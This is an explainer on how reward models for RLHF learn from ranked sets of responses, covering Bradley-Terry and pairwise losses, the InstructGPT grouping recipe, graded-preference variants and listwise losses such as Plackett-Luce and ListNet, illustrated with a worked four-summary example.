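# Ranking losses, group accuracy and reward spread in reward model training

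## Reward models and ranked sets of responses

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for better responses. Developers use reward models to train language models on qualities that nobody can write as a rule, such as helpfulness or good style. People can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, but they cannot grade every answer a language model writes during training. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to grade the language model's answers.

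The procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a language model that already follows instructions, and it has two steps:

1. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model whose scores agree with those comparisons as well as possible.
2. The language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In this role the language model goes by the name of policy.

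*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied this recipe to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of a helpful answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

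In the usual formulation, the policy $\pi$ does not chase reward alone. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it learned from. Without it, according to Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, the policy's text becomes less coherent.

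### Inside a reward model

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model processes text from left to right and, at each token (a word or piece of a word), computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a small linear head, which outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state.

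In the common build that Lambert describes, the model reads the prompt and the response together, and the head acts on the hidden state at the last real token. That position is the natural choice, since a left-to-right model has taken in the whole response only when it reaches the end. (Other kinds of reward model score every token or every step of a chain of reasoning.)

The reward model does not have to be the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

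### Why only score differences count

Nobody tells the reward model that a given answer deserves a 1.2. The data record only that an annotator preferred one response to another, so getting from there to numbers takes an assumption about how preferences arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that an annotator prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

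Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, interpret the formula using a model of behaviour from the economics of choice. In this model, an annotator perceives each response's true value plus some random error, and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the logistic function $\sigma$ gives the choice probabilities exactly.

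Only the difference $r_i - r_j$ enters. Add 10 to the score of every response to a prompt and each predicted preference stays where it was, so no quantity of comparisons within that prompt can tell the two sets of scores apart. The amount added can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) makes this precise by calling two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends on the prompt alone:

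$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x).$$

Equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences. They also imply the same best policy, because the optimum of the penalised objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}},$$

and adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor.

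So the missing information doesn't harm the ideal policy, but it does limit how scores can be interpreted. If a reward model gives 3 to a poem and 1 to an answer about tax law, that is no evidence that the poem is better, because no annotator compared them. The model will still produce some overall score level for each prompt, since one set of weights handles all of them, but comparisons within prompts never test that level.

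Developers can fix the level by convention. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward function becomes unique once developers set the reward of one reference response. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by a constant so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero, which fixes the overall level but not the level of each prompt. A more radical remedy is to collect comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would tie the levels together. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that Bradley-Terry does not in theory require both responses to answer the same prompt. It also argues that comparisons across prompts can be easier to get right, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. Developers still usually compare responses to the same prompt.

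### Why annotators rank whole sets

An annotator who compares two responses reads the prompt and both responses to produce one judgment. An annotator who ranks $K$ responses also reads the prompt and each response once, but the ranking gives a comparison for every pair, or $K(K-1)/2$ in total. Four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Collecting the same 6 comparisons as separate tasks would take 6 readings of the prompt and 12 readings of responses, instead of one reading of the prompt and one of each of the four responses. Ouyang and colleagues said they had labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time to collect comparisons faster.

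The 6 comparisons provide less information than 6 independent ones, though. Six independent pairwise verdicts on four responses have 64 possible outcomes, and 40 of those contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking allows only the 24 consistent orders. Once the annotator has placed A above B and B above C, A must be above C, even if the annotator never compares the two directly. An annotator who misjudges one response can also get several pairs wrong at once.

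Researchers who work with ranked data treat one ranking of a set as correct and measure or train against it. This ranking, called the reference order, may come from people, an AI judge or a stronger reward model. It is correct only by convention, and human labelers can disagree about the order. In the InstructGPT project, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

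Annotators do not always rank every response. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) use one description for full and partial rankings, in which an annotator sees a set of responses and names the best $k$ in order. When $k=1$, this is a best-of-set choice. Larger values give partial rankings, up to a full ranking of the set. These forms differ in how many pairs of responses they order, as these cases with four responses show.

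| What the annotator reports | Form | Pairs put in order, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C, then D | Full ranking | 6 |
| A, then B; nothing about C against D | Partial ranking (top two) | 5 |
| A is the best | Best-of-set choice | 3 |
| A, then B and C level, then D | Ranking with a tie | 5, plus one tie |

The partial ranking and the ranking with a tie each leave one pair without an order. In the partial ranking, the judgment on C and D is missing. In the ranking with a tie, the annotator has compared B and C and found them equally good, so their scores should be close together. Annotation schemes often invite ties. The InstructGPT interface encouraged them between outputs of similar quality, and *Are You Sure?* (2024) instructs an AI judge to rank seven responses and write an equals sign between any two of equal quality. Plain Bradley-Terry leaves no probability for a tie,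 since its probabilities for "A wins" and "B wins" already add up to one. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) therefore uses a generalised version that gives ties their own probability.

Much of this detail is never used in training. Tang and Feng observe that current methods usually break richer feedback down into pairs. They add that many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. With four responses, that leaves one of the six possible pairs.

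### Groups in policy training

Sets of responses to one prompt, or groups, also appear in the second step of RLHF, where they serve another purpose. The policy samples $K$ responses to a prompt, the reward model gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, and each response receives an advantage: its reward relative to its group, which sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards that response (if positive) or away from it (if negative). The older algorithm PPO gets its point of comparison from an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict reward. Group methods save that network and use the other samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with 64 responses per question, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, while REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues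 brought to RLHF from earlier work by Kool and others, subtracts the mean reward of the other responses:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}, \qquad A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the estimate of the policy's gradient unbiased. The RLOO advantage equals $r_i$ minus the full group mean, times $K/(K-1)$, so the two formulas differ mainly in the division by the standard deviation (the reward spread). Implementations of that division vary slightly. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation with $K$ in the denominator; using $K-1$ instead would shrink every advantage by about 13% in a group of four and by less than 1% in a group of 64. *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards are equal. Neither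 advantage depends on the arbitrary level of the scores, since adding 10 to every reward also adds 10 to the group mean. *DeepSeekMath* similarly argues in GRPO's favour that reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, and that a group-relative advantage also uses their scores comparatively.

### Four responses and two learners

A small example illustrates both kinds of learning. A language model writes four summaries of a news article in response to one prompt. An annotator ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst, which gives the reference order. A partly trained reward model scores all four summaries.

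| Response | Place in the reference order | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 3 | 1.2 |
| D | 4 | −0.5 |

Sorting the summaries by score gives the order A, C, B, D. Only B and C are in the wrong order, and their scores differ by just 0.2. The minus sign on D's score has no meaning by itself, because adding 0.5 to all four scores would bring D to zero without changing any comparison.

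The reward model learns from the reference order in the middle column of the table. Training changes the model's scores but not that order, so correcting the mistake means raising B's score relative to C's. The policy learns from the scores in the right-hand column, which stay fixed while training changes the probability of writing each summary. If these four summaries were its group, GRPO and RLOO would both push the policy harder towards C than towards B, because neither formula uses the annotator's ranking.

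In practice, the reward model and the policy seldom train on the same responses. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward models were between responses from earlier, supervised models, with some from policies already in reinforcement learning. The policy trains on on-policy responses, which it has just sampled and no annotator has ranked. Developers can reduce this mismatch by updating the reward model as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* tried this in an iterative version of GRPO, which builds new reward-model training data from the policy's latest samples and mixes in 10% of the older data.

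Some methods train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* treats the policy's probabilities, relative to the starting model's, as an implicit reward and fits them to the preference data. Tang and Feng extend this approach from pairs to best-of-set choices and partial rankings. Because these methods train the policy directly, their results are only indirect evidence about how well a ranking trains a separate reward model.

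## Pairwise losses on a ranked set

Most reward models learn from two responses at a time. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between their scores. It is large when the response the annotator preferred has the lower score, and small when that response scores clearly higher. Developers can apply this loss to a ranked set by splitting the ranking into pairs, but how they batch and weight those pairs affects what the reward model learns.

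### Deriving the loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability to every possible preference, so developers can look for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. Lambert starts from a version of the model in which each response has a positive strength and wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, call the preferred response $w$ and the other $l$, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_w}$:

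$$P(w \succ l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}} = \sigma(r_w-r_l).$$

If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Maximum likelihood means choosing the reward model's weights to make that product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the sum into a loss to minimise:

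$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

With $\Delta = r_w - r_l$, the loss for each pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which some code computes as $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower.

Lambert notes that maximising the average probability of the recorded preferences would be a different objective from minimising the log loss. The log loss penalises confident mistakes much more. If the model gives one recorded preference a 1% chance and another a 0.01% chance, their log losses are 4.6 and 9.2, but they would add almost the same amount to an average probability.

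*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. The outcome is which response the annotator preferred, and the reward difference gives the log odds.

RankNet, which Christopher Burges and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2005 to order search results, already used a loss of the same form. A neural network scores each document, the logistic function turns the difference between two scores into a probability, and training reduces the cross-entropy between that probability and a target. A target of 1 gives exactly the loss above. RankNet also allows a target of one half for two documents that should tie.

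### How one pair changes two scores

Differentiating the loss on one pair gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_w} = -\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_l} = +\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Gradient descent moves against these derivatives, so it pushes the preferred response's score up and the other score down with equal strength. Both derivatives have magnitude $\sigma(-\Delta)$, the probability the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. This is 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3, 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.95 when the preferred response trails by 3, so misordered pairs have the largest effect. The magnitude never exceeds 1, which limits the damage from a single wrong label.

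The loss never reaches zero either. Once a model orders all its training pairs correctly, multiplying every score by a constant greater than one lowers the loss without changing the order. Long training can therefore inflate the scores without improving the ranking.

In practice training adjusts the model's weights, which all responses share. The gradient for the weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,(\nabla_\theta r_w - \nabla_\theta r_l).$$

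Anything that changes both scores equally cancels out, so training acts on what distinguishes the two responses. That can be quality, but if the responses annotators prefer also tend to be longer, the model can learn to reward length.

### Six pairs from one ranking

The four news summaries from the earlier example have the reference order A, B, C, D and scores of 2.0, 1.0, 1.2 and −0.5. Splitting the ranking into all its pairs gives six losses.

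| Preferred, other | Score difference | Loss | Force on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A, C | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| A, D | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B, C | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B, D | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| C, D | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The losses add up to about 1.93, a mean of 0.32 per pair. The one misordered pair, B and C, accounts for 0.80, or 41% of the total.

Each summary appears in three pairs, so its score receives three pushes, some in opposite directions. B gains 0.55 from the comparison with C and 0.18 from the one with D, and loses 0.27 from the one with A, for a net push of +0.46. The net push is +0.65 for A, −0.71 for C and −0.41 for D. If training could move the scores directly, a step of 0.2 times these amounts would put B at 1.09 and C at 1.06, correcting their order.

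Adding up the six losses treats the pairs as independent judgments. With four equal scores, it therefore gives each of the 24 possible rankings a probability of 1/64 instead of 1/24. The sum is still a workable training loss, but it is not the likelihood of the ranking. (The Plackett-Luce model, which the next section covers, provides one.)

### The InstructGPT recipe

Ouyang and colleagues used all the pairs when they trained InstructGPT's reward model in 2022. For a prompt with $K$ ranked responses (four to nine), the loss was the average over its pairs:

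$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{i \succ j}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt equal weight. Otherwise, a prompt with nine responses would carry six times the weight of a prompt with four. The division also means that each comparison in the larger set counts a sixth as much as one in the smaller set.

The more distinctive choice was to keep all of a prompt's pairs together as one element of a training batch. Ouyang and colleagues had found that when they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They attribute this to repetition, because each response belongs to $K-1$ pairs and shuffling can spread it over as many as $K-1$ separate weight updates, or eight for a set of nine. Their reward model tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once, and a single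 pass through shuffled pairs already repeats every response several times. With all the pairs in one batch element, the whole ranking contributes to a single weight update.

Grouping also saves computation. Scoring 36 pairs separately takes 72 forward passes through the reward model, two for each pair. Scoring them as a group takes nine, one for each response, and the 36 differences are then simple subtractions. The gradients on each response's score can also be summed before backpropagation through the network.

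The rest of the recipe was as follows:

- The training set had about 33,000 prompts, and the model went through it once.
- Each batch held 64 prompts, and so up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons.
- Pairs that the labelers had marked as ties were left out.
- The learning rate started at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and fell to a tenth of that by the end.

Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra passes through the data quickly raised the loss on held-out comparisons. Lambert says that reward models in general are most commonly trained for a single pass.

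Ouyang and colleagues write that grouping greatly improved accuracy and log loss on held-out data, but they give no figures for the comparison. To test how well the finished method generalised, they divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Pair accuracy, the share of pairs that the model put in the labelers' order, was 69.6% for the held-out labelers and 72.4% for the labelers in the training groups. The labelers agreed with one another at about the same rate.

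### Keeping responses together in CheemsRM

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) later adopted the same principle with a different batching rule in *CHEEMS*. They built a Chinese reward model, CheemsRM, from about 27,900 prompts with roughly five responses each. Their program fills each batch prompt by prompt and moves any responses that don't fit to the next batch. No response appears twice, but the loss never compares responses in different batches. If three of a prompt's five responses fit and two move on, training uses only four of the ten possible pairs.

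Their loss also includes the average squared score, $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$, which keeps scores near zero and so counteracts the inflation described above. This term also sets the overall level of the scores, which the pairwise loss alone does not determine.

The training rankings came from human annotators, who ranked responses to a small share of the prompts, and from GPT-4o, which compared every pair of responses in a larger set. GPT-4o's judgments sometimes formed cycles, so Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on the human data and used it to filter those judgments until a consistent partial order remained. They also balanced the data so that the longer response was not preferred too often.

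A reward model trained only on the AI-labelled data reached a pair accuracy of 77.8% on the public prompts in the project's own benchmark, and adding the filter raised this to 83.7%. The published ablations vary the data but not the batching, so CheemsRM's good results are weak evidence for the batching rule.

### Pairs that follow from other pairs

The InstructGPT recipe includes pairs whose order already follows from other pairs in the ranking. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate five AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers, and used the ratings to train reward models for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. When they included the implied pairs, training accuracy rose to nearly 90% but test accuracy stayed below 60%. They therefore kept only the pairs of neighbours in each ranking,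 which are four of the ten possible pairs.

This seems to conflict with the InstructGPT result, in which a model trained on all the pairs generalised well. Batching could explain the difference. If Bao and colleagues shuffled their pairs, they would have met the problem that Ouyang and colleagues had described. Each hypothesis appears four times in one pass through the data when all ten pairs are used, but only once or twice when just the neighbouring pairs are used. If so, dropping the extra pairs helps because it reduces repetition, and keeping all ten pairs in the same batch would have helped too.

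Noisy labels are another possible cause, because misjudging one hypothesis produces errors that agree with one another. A large model can memorise this pattern, but the pattern will not carry over to new hypotheses. Scientific promise is also hard to judge. Bao and colleagues found that independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

The gap between 90% and 60% may also overstate the harm. Pairs from opposite ends of a ranking tend to be easier than neighbours, so including them raises training accuracy even if the model has learned nothing more. The study's main test set left out the inferable pairs, which makes it harder than the full set of ten pairs. Training on neighbours alone also did not always produce high test accuracy. In a comparison of base models with fixed settings, the best one levelled off at about 61%, although a model tuned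 for biology reached 69% on novelty.

*T-pro 2.0* (2025), which describes a Russian-language reasoning model, reports evidence in the other direction from an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the results of tournaments between responses. Removing the pairs inferred by transitivity lowered all six reported scores on a Russian version of RewardBench 2, in one case from 0.453 to 0.324. Adding more inferred pairs helped slightly.

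In the running example, dropping the extra pairs and keeping only the neighbouring ones (A and B, B and C, C and D) raises the mean loss from 0.32 to 0.43, because the misordered pair is then one of only three.

| Response | Net push, mean over all six pairs | Net push, mean over three neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| B | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| C | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| D | −0.07 | −0.05 |

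Training on neighbouring pairs concentrates on the mistake between B and C, while training on the full set pushes A up and D down more strongly. A pair that can be inferred from the others therefore still affects the loss, even though it adds no new judgment. It can also help when the model has a neighbouring pair wrong, since a comparison with a more distant response gives the model another way to learn the right order.

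The experiments do not show which choice is better, because Ouyang and colleagues changed the batching and kept all the pairs, while the other two teams changed the set of pairs. A direct test would train on the same rankings with and without the inferable pairs, and try both shuffling and grouping the pairs in each case. Until someone runs it, grouping is the safer default, because it removes the repetition and uses less computation.

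### Using the strength of a preference

A ranking does not show how much better one response is than the next. In some datasets, annotators also grade whether a response is slightly better, better or significantly better than another. Plain Bradley-Terry training ignores these grades. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three simple ways to include them.

| Variant | Loss on one pair | Typical values, strongest grade first |
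|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $p$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

The margin comes from Meta's Llama 2. It requires a bigger lead for a stronger preference. A pair with a margin of 3 still receives a force of one half when the preferred response is 3 ahead. Scaling, which HelpSteer2's developers proposed, multiplies the force and sets no target for the lead. The soft label is RankNet's cross-entropy with a target probability $p$ between one half and 1. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, so each grade of preference has a finite target lead. For $p=0.95$ the target lead is 2.9, and training pulls the scores back together if the lead grows beyond that.

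These methods can produce very different forces from the same annotation. Suppose the annotator had marked summary A as significantly better than D. The model already scores A 2.5 higher than D, so plain Bradley-Terry applies a force of 0.08. A margin of 3 raises that to 0.62, scaling the loss by 3 raises it to 0.23, and a soft label of 0.95 lowers it to 0.03.

None of them has become standard. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. Bao and colleagues used a margin proportional to the gap between a scientist's two ratings, multiplied by an adjustable weight. The best weight was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine, where the margin did not help.

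Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers have to choose these values by hand, with no model of how annotators assign grades. Their alternative learns the boundaries between grades from the data. It places a series of thresholds $\zeta$ along the line of possible score differences, and the probability of a grade is

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}}-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}}-\Delta),$$

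where the two thresholds are the grade's boundaries. Suppose "better" covers the range from 1.5 to 3. If the preferred response leads by 2, the model gives that grade a probability of 35%, with 27% for "significantly better" and the rest for weaker grades, ties and reversals. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together to make the recorded grades more probable. The loss includes a penalty on large thresholds, because otherwise a model that had every grade right could go on lowering its loss by stretching scores and thresholds together.

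The best-performing version uses symmetric thresholds for "better" and "worse". Afsharrad and colleagues compared it with plain Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, using Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2. It reduced the number of misordered pairs from 433 to 282. It also reduced the mean error margin, which is how far ahead the wrong response was when the model made a mistake, from 3.827 to 0.501.

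The drop in the number of errors is more convincing than the drop in their mean margin. The margin depends on the scale of the scores, and dividing every score by 7.6 would reduce the mean by the same amount without correcting any pairs. The largest errors shrank by a similar factor, from about 20 to no more than 2.5, which is consistent with a change of scale. Such a change is plausible because the models trained for eight passes through the data, long enough for plain Bradley-Terry scores to inflate, while the penalty on thresholds restrains the scale of the ordinal model. Dividing each model's margins by the standard deviation of its scores would show how much of the drop in margin is not due to scale.

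The results against the three simpler variants are mixed. Afsharrad and colleagues tested three base models, two training datasets and two benchmarks, and their mirrored version had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations. It was clearly better at predicting the grades themselves. On held-out HelpSteer2 data, 72.5% of its predictions were within one grade of the annotator's, compared with 48.7% for the best simpler model after the team had fitted thresholds to that model's finished scores. Consistent grading mistakes also had little effect on its accuracy. Shifting every label by one grade left its RewardBench average between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels.

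*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) grades individual responses instead of comparisons. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and training raises the probability that the preferred response's rating is higher than the other's. The general approach reduces to Bradley-Terry when ratings are continuous and follow a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. Because the scale is fixed, training can also use labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad" for individual responses. These labels let good answers to different prompts both receive high ratings, which comparisons within a prompt do not ensure. Adding them improved ranking only slightly, raising the 32-billion-parameter version's average over three benchmarks from 68.5 to 68.9.

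## Listwise losses on a ranked set

Adding up the pairwise losses on a ranking treats one judgment as several independent ones. A listwise loss instead applies a single function to the scores of the whole group, though *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the term for pairwise losses summed over a set. Most listwise losses come from research on search engines, where a model has to order documents for a query. In reward modeling, the prompt replaces the query and the responses replace the documents. The Plackett-Luce likelihood needs only an order of the responses, while ListNet and the losses aimed at ranking metrics need a grade for each response.

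### The Plackett-Luce likelihood

The Plackett-Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of the $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each stage, the chance of picking a response is its share of the exponentiated scores still available. If response 1 is the best in the reference order, response 2 the next best and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

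$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

The product stops at $K-1$ because the last response has no competitors. Taking the negative logarithm gives the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\log\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j} - r_k\Big].$$

*Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) called training with this loss ListMLE, after maximum likelihood estimation. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the same model to analyse how reward models learn from ranked sets. With two responses there is only one stage, and its probability is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}) = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

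The four news summaries have the reference order A, B, C, D and scores of 2.0, 1.0, 1.2 and −0.5. The calculation for them has three stages.

| Stage | Still available | Annotator's pick | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 7.39 / 14.03 = 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 2 | B, C, D | B | 2.72 / 6.64 = 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 3.32 / 3.93 = 0.85 | 0.17 |

The total loss is about 1.70, which means the reference order has a probability of 18%. The order that matches the scores, A, C, B, D, has a probability of 22%. A reward model that gave all four summaries the same score would assign 1/24, or 4%, to every order, for a loss of 3.18. More than half of the 1.70 comes from the second stage, where C has a higher score than the annotator's pick.

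At each stage, gradient descent pushes the picked response's score up by one minus its probability, and pushes every other available response's score down by its own probability. Adding the three stages gives net pushes of +0.47 for A, +0.40 for B, −0.58 for C and −0.29 for D. The summed pairwise losses push all four scores more strongly in the same directions.

Although the model picks from the top, early in training the strongest push is on the lowest-ranked response, D. If all four scores are equal, the pushes on A, B, C and D are +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. D receives the strongest push because it loses at all three stages, while A takes part only in the first. Xiaofeng Zhu (2020), in *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings*, lists as one of the model's limitations that it gives no preference to highly relevant documents.

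Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, describe an equivalent way to generate a Plackett-Luce ranking by adding independent Gumbel noise to every score and sorting the results. With only two responses, the same noise gives the Bradley-Terry model. In a larger group, the chance that B ranks above C is still $\sigma(r_B-r_C)$, whatever the other responses are. But the six pairwise outcomes among four responses are not independent, because they all depend on the same four noisy values, which also rules out cycles.

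The noise assumption can lead to wrong predicted probabilities when responses resemble one another. Suppose annotators comparing A and C pick each equally often, and the group also contains a near-copy of C. With equal scores for all three, Plackett-Luce gives A a one-in-three chance of ranking first, but annotators who see C and its near-copy as a single option would still pick A about half the time. This can happen in practice because samples from one language model are often near-copies.

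The time needed to compute the loss grows in proportion to $K$, because the sums in the denominators can be built up from the last response to the first. The number of pairs grows with $K^2$. This difference mattered for search engines with hundreds of documents per query. For a reward model, the passes through the language model take nearly all the time, so speed is a poor reason to choose ListMLE over a grouped pairwise loss. Xia and colleagues also note that the loss is convex in the scores. That doesn't make it convex in the weights of a neural network, so training can still reach different solutions.

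### Partial rankings, best-of-set choices and ties

The stages make some incomplete rankings easy to use. When an annotator names the best $k$ responses in order, the loss stops after $k$ stages. A best-of-set choice uses only the first stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j} - r_{\text{best}}.$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier with $K$ classes. For the summaries, the loss is 0.64, and training pushes A's score up by 0.47 and the other three scores down by 0.19, 0.24 and 0.04.

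Responses that the annotator left unranked still appear in the denominators. If the annotator ranks A and B and leaves out C and D, the pushes on C and D are −0.74 and −0.13. C falls faster only because its current score is higher. This narrows the gap between C and D but does not reflect a preference between them, since the annotator gave none.

Other incomplete rankings are harder because their probability is a sum over several orders, not a single product. If the annotator says only that D is the worst of four responses, developers would have to add up the probabilities of the six orders that put D last. If A and B have each beaten C but nobody has compared A with B, they would have to add up the probabilities of two orders, A then B then C and B then A then C.

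Ties raise a similar difficulty, since Plackett-Luce, like Bradley-Terry, leaves no probability for them. Suppose the annotator places A first, B and C level, and D last. Several treatments are possible, and they do not mean the same thing:

- Xia and colleagues picked one order at random from those consistent with the labels. If B happens to land above C, a single pass of training teaches a preference that nobody expressed.
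- Averaging the loss over both orders avoids this. The average treats B and C identically and is convex, so it is lowest when their scores are equal.
- Adding the probabilities of both orders, 18% and 22%, gives 40% and a loss of 0.92. This treats the order of B and C as unknown, so it does little to bring their scores together once both are well above D.
- Xiaofeng Zhu's method replaces the choice of single documents with steps through the rating levels, from highest to lowest. Eight responses with only two different ratings then need two steps instead of eight.

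Averaging over the possible orders is appropriate when responses are genuinely tied, and adding over them when a judgment is missing. Both methods take a lot of computation when many responses are tied, since even five tied responses have 120 possible orders.

### ListNet and the size of labels

A ranking doesn't record how far apart the responses are in quality. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two groups, one with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. ListMLE treats the groups identically, although the responses in the second are almost equally good.

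ListNet, which Cao, Qin and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Learning to Rank*, uses the sizes. It starts with a numerical label $\ell_i$ for each response, turns the labels into one set of probabilities and the scores into another, and trains the second set to match the first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ListNet}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i.$$

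Each $q_i$ is the probability that response $i$ comes first under Plackett-Luce. *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank* (2017) explains that ListNet and ListMLE both build on that distribution. Cao and colleagues also defined a version of ListNet that matches the probabilities of entire rankings. It sums over 24 orders for four responses and 362,880 for nine, so practical implementations use the top-one version above, whose computation grows in proportion to $K$.

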